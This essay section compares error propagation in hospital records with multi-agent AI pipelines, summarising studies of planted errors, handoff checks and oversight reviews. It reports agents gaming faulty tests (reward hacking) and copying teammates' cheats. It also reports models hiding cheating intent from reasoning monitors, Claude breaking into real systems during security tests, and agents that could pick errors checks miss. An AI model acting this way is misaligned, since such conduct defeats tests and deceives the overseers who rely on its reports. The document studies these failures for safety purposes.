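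All these checks compare a new text with the conversation or record it was based on. They do not test how often a model would flag a correct old entry, or whether it can find one that is outdated or contradicts another. Finding such entries requires comparing parts of the record with each other, which was possible in the "PE" case because the original note was still in the computer.

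## How errors pass through chains of AI agents and human reviewers

An AI system in a hospital usually writes for a clinician, who could still ask the patient. Other organisations build chains made up mostly of AI agents, which are language models with a set role and sometimes tools. A person may see only the final output. Researchers can plant errors in such a chain and count how many survive each stage, because they can read everything the agents write.

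### What each agent receives

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a typical pipeline of four agents to answer questions about companies' finances, using the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as evidence.

| Agent | What it receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The question and the company's filings | Exact figures |
| Analyst | The researcher's text | Yearly changes and ratios |
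| Writer | The analyst's text | A report of 300 to 500 words |
| Reviewer | The writer's report | An edited report, checked for consistency |

Only the researcher sees the filings, and the later agents get no record of where a figure came from or how certain it is. A family doctor with only a discharge summary has about as little information, but can call the patient.

In a hypothetical example from Singh and Pawar, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent, and the writer blames the rise on supply chain disruptions. The reviewer finds the report well reasoned. Anyone who doubts the 8.3 per cent now has to find the two figures behind it, and the supply chain explanation contains no figure to check.

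### How detection fell along the pipeline

To measure this, the experimenters changed 346 figures in the researcher agent's answers to 140 questions. They moved amounts of money and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then looked for the errors in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with the right answers, the supporting passages and the researcher agent's original text.

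| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Errors found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned figures into calculations, and again when the writer turned calculations into prose. The reviewer's editing made little difference.

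Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline makes errors harder to see. They are probably right, but some errors may have dropped out of the text. When they ran a second version without checks, only 60.7 per cent of the planted errors were still in the final report. A checker can't flag a figure that the writer left out, so the 23.7 per cent of errors that neither checker found at the last stage may include some that were no longer there. They also say that every error was detectable at the first stage, although in their own table the two checkers missed about eight of them there.

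Four other models looked for the errors at the first stage, where they should be easiest to find. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0 per cent, and the worst, Llama 3 70B, found 51.4 per cent. All four found wrong percentages more often than wrong amounts of money, because a false figure for Boeing's costs can be believable. A newer model might detect more inconsistencies, but if nothing in the text contradicts the false figure, it could detect the error only if it had memorized the company's accounts.

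### Checks at every handover

Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it three ways to test boundary checks, which compare each output with source evidence.

| Outcome | No check | One check after the last agent | A check at each of the three handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
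| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but the experiment can't show how much the timing mattered by itself. The final check could flag an error, but no agent came after it to correct the error, so the first two columns describe the same process and the 2.3-point difference between them is probably chance. The checks at the handovers not only came earlier but also led to corrections.

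In the first experiment, the number-matching program found 67.1 per cent of the errors in the reviewer's output. If a final check did as well and somebody removed everything it flagged, at most 33 per cent of errors would survive. By that estimate, the power to correct accounts for more than half of the gap between 58.4 and 16.2 per cent, and timing accounts for the rest. The split is only approximate because the two experiments used different models and slightly different matching rules.

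The checks also compared each number with a list of correct values, which an organisation wouldn't have if it needed the pipeline to find them. A real boundary check would have to find the figure in a long filing, and might pick the wrong year or the wrong line. It would probably also raise more false alarms than the one in 266 that Singh and Pawar report. Their 16.2 per cent is roughly what such checks can achieve with almost perfect access to the source.

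In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent deleted the incorrect figure without inserting the correct one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might follow corrections better.

Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. But the score differed by 0.28 points between the two versions in which nobody corrected anything, so part of the drop may be chance. The scoring model also rated reports only on consistency, so it could give a consistent report with a false figure a higher score than an accurate one with a gap.

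### Why the later checks found few new errors

Singh and Pawar predict how many errors will get past all three checks by multiplying the share that escapes each one:

*24.6% × 48.3% × 89.3% = 10.6%*

This is the same calculation as for a series of independent reviewers, and it fails for the same reason. In the experiment, 23.1 per cent of errors escaped all three checks, and this is the right figure to compare with the researchers' 10.6 per cent. They instead use the 16.2 per cent that survived in the final report, and attribute the difference to rounding and formatting. That figure excludes errors that escaped every check but disappeared because the writer left them out.

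The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85. An independent second check would have caught about 44 of those 85, but the second and third checks together caught only about five. All three ran the same program, so a figure the program couldn't match at the first handover probably went undetected at the later ones too.

The escape rates also make the last check look worse than it was, because they are shares of all 346 errors, including those that were already gone from the text.

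| Check | Errors still in the text | Errors caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

The first check had already flagged nearly all the errors that the second check caught, but the analyst had left them in. Repeating the correction seems to have helped. The share of errors still present fell by 46 percentage points between the analyst's text and the writer's with the checks, compared with 26 points without them. A second check can therefore be useful even if it finds almost nothing new, because agents, like family doctors, do not always act on the first message.

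Using different models as checkers would help only partly. When two of the models in the first-stage test examined the same errors, the number that both missed was 1.6 to 2.4 times what it would have been if they had erred independently.

### Structured handoffs between agents

A less demanding measure is to hand over work in a fixed format, as doctors do with I-PASS. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this by having a planner, an executor and a critic answer each of 673 multiple-choice questions in turn. All three agents could see the question, so the later ones could work out the answer themselves. In the simple version, each agent only passed on its answer. In the "accountable" version, the agents had defined roles, the system checked the format of each answer, and a log showed which agent had changed it.

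Barrak compared the two versions for eight combinations of models on three sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The largest gain, from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent, came on programming questions with Claude in all three roles. The results table shows no gain of more than four points on logic questions, though the paper's text gives a gain of seven for one combination.

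The handoff itself may have contributed little to the largest gain. Claude answered 53.5 per cent of the programming questions correctly when it worked alone, and 96.1 per cent as the planner in the accountable version, before any handoff. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came at the first step, perhaps because the instructions were different. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the planner and the whole chain both scored 89.0 per cent on these questions.

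Structure may do more to protect good work from a poor reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99.2 per cent of the programming questions correctly. A chain with Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o as the critic scored 71.7 per cent in the simple version, so the critic must have replaced many right answers with wrong ones. The same chain scored 98.4 per cent in the accountable version.

Accountable chains cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the best of them did only slightly better than Gemini alone. Barrak could trace each mistake to an agent only because the right answers were known. In ordinary use, an organisation would need a substitute for those answers, such as software tests or another model's judgement.

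### When the evidence is incomplete

Structured output can also give false reassurance. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, prepared 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance regulator. Each case came in four versions: with clean evidence, with evidence compressed so that details were lost, with parts missing, and with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited that decision, and then handled the case at an escalation stage meant to correct errors.

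Only 42 to 52 per cent of the outputs had the required format on clean evidence, depending on the stage, compared with 53 to 88 per cent on degraded evidence. A company that monitored only formatting would therefore conclude that its pipeline worked better when the evidence was worse.

The audit stage detected the problem in all 141 correctly formatted outputs based on degraded evidence, but the escalation stage then recovered none of its 112 cases. Detecting that evidence is missing does not restore it, though Rahman cautions that a system able to retrieve documents or consult a person might do better.

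These results are weak evidence about accuracy, because they rely on the model's own output to determine whether each stage succeeded. Every correctly formatted output based on clean evidence counted as a success, and every output based on degraded evidence as a failure. No person checked whether the decisions were right, and Rahman ran the full experiment only once.

Hu (2026) reports in *Silence Is Endorsement* that automated monitors also approve risky actions more readily when a summary leaves out the note that a claim was unverified.

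### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

The agents in the financial pipeline could not recognise the errors they passed on. By contrast, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that knowingly broke a rule. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model.

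Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Each agent was instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

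When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record, where an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. What agents saw in the record greatly changed their behaviour, as these results from several of the experiments show.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
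| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer could read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Few reviewers in hospitals or AI pipelines catch nearly as many, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it. These agents could see the rejection, unlike staff who restore a penicillin allergy to a patient's record without knowing it was disproved.

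Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. They may also copy a cheat because it shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. If so, removing a rejected cheat from the record might stop it from spreading, but Vaid has not tested this.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A colleague's doubt about "gastritis" may likewise have more effect before the diagnosis reaches the problem list, although nobody has tested this.

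Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. However, these notes came from a different problem, whereas a doctor who takes over a case receives notes about the same patient, including the error.

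Vaid also linked 256 agents in networks. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and no people took part, so the experiments do not show whether a human reviewer would have influenced the agents differently or copied the cheat too.

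### An outside review of a company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes how dangerous the company's Claude models might be, is part of a real oversight chain that includes people. The source evidence includes test results and records of what the models did. Anthropic summarised this evidence in an internal report and then published a redacted version. One section contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, so one of the reviewers belongs to the model family under review.

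METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, received the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part about misalignment, or AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

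Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reasoned well and still overrated the monitoring. The doctor who read only the summary of a pathology report had the same problem.

METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report, which was itself a summary, so they could not have noticed anything that Anthropic's staff had overlooked or left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

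For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data as well as the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Better access may have made METR more critical, but the two reviews asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

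### How hospital and AI chains differ

| Feature | Hospital chain | AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | The patient is often nearby, but clinicians may not ask | The designer decides which agents see the source |
| New evidence over time | Symptoms and tests can expose a wrong diagnosis | A finished document stays the same |
| Shared errors | Colleagues have similar training and read the same notes | Several agents may be the same model |
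| Logs | Notes rarely show what a clinician examined | The system can store every input and output |
| Speed | Checks take minutes, and errors may spread for years | Checks and errors can both take seconds |
| Incentives | Saving time, meeting billing rules | Passing tests; for the company, releasing its models |
| Deception | Most wrong entries are honest mistakes | An agent might hide what it did |

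Access to the source is the easiest of these to change in an AI chain. A hospital can't bring the patient back for every later reader of the record, but Singh and Pawar could have given the filings to all four agents. The agents would still have to open them, and clinicians who have the full record often don't open it.

In a hospital, returning pain or a new troponin result may expose a wrong diagnosis of "gastritis". Last year's accounts produce no new evidence of this kind, so a false figure can go uncorrected until someone opens the filing or a decision based on it goes wrong. Agents that run code do get new results, but in Vaid's experiments the misleading evidence came from the faulty test.

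Doctors share mistakes too, but unlike doctors, the AI agents in a chain can all be copies of one model. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, all four agents were the same small model. Mixing models from different companies would only partly reduce the problem of shared mistakes.

Complete logs should be an AI chain's greatest advantage because they can show exactly which documents an agent opened, but someone has to search the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from seven months earlier.

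Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents as serious. No hospital could review its records on that scale. But the reviewer was again a Claude model, so it might overlook the same things as the models it was checking. Vaid notes that the written reasoning in a transcript can also leave out the real cause of a model's actions.

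Automated checks can be very fast. The three in the financial pipeline added about 0.9 seconds in total, while a second nurse's check of a medicine takes minutes. The program already had the answers, so a realistic check would take longer, but probably still seconds or minutes. Errors also spread faster between AI agents. Doctors had years to question the false embolism diagnosis, whereas cheating nearly tripled in Vaid's networks within a few rounds. A person who approves the work at the end of such a chain can read only a small part of it.

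Clinicians have shifts to finish and bills to justify, while an AI agent may have been rewarded in training for passing tests. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. The people around the chain also have incentives, since a company that wants to release a model would rather read that it is safe.

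The possibility of deception limits the hospital comparison most. Doctors sometimes record examinations they did not perform, but they rarely want the next doctor to believe a wrong diagnosis. The cheats in Vaid's experiments were visible in the code, which helps explain why the AI reviewer caught nearly all of them. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues, who penalized models during training when their written reasoning showed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

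In a hospital, chance and circumstance largely determine which errors no reviewer can detect. An agent trying to get something past its reviewers could choose such errors on purpose. Singh and Pawar planted errors at random, so a chain that did well in their test might still fail against an agent that chose errors the checks would miss.
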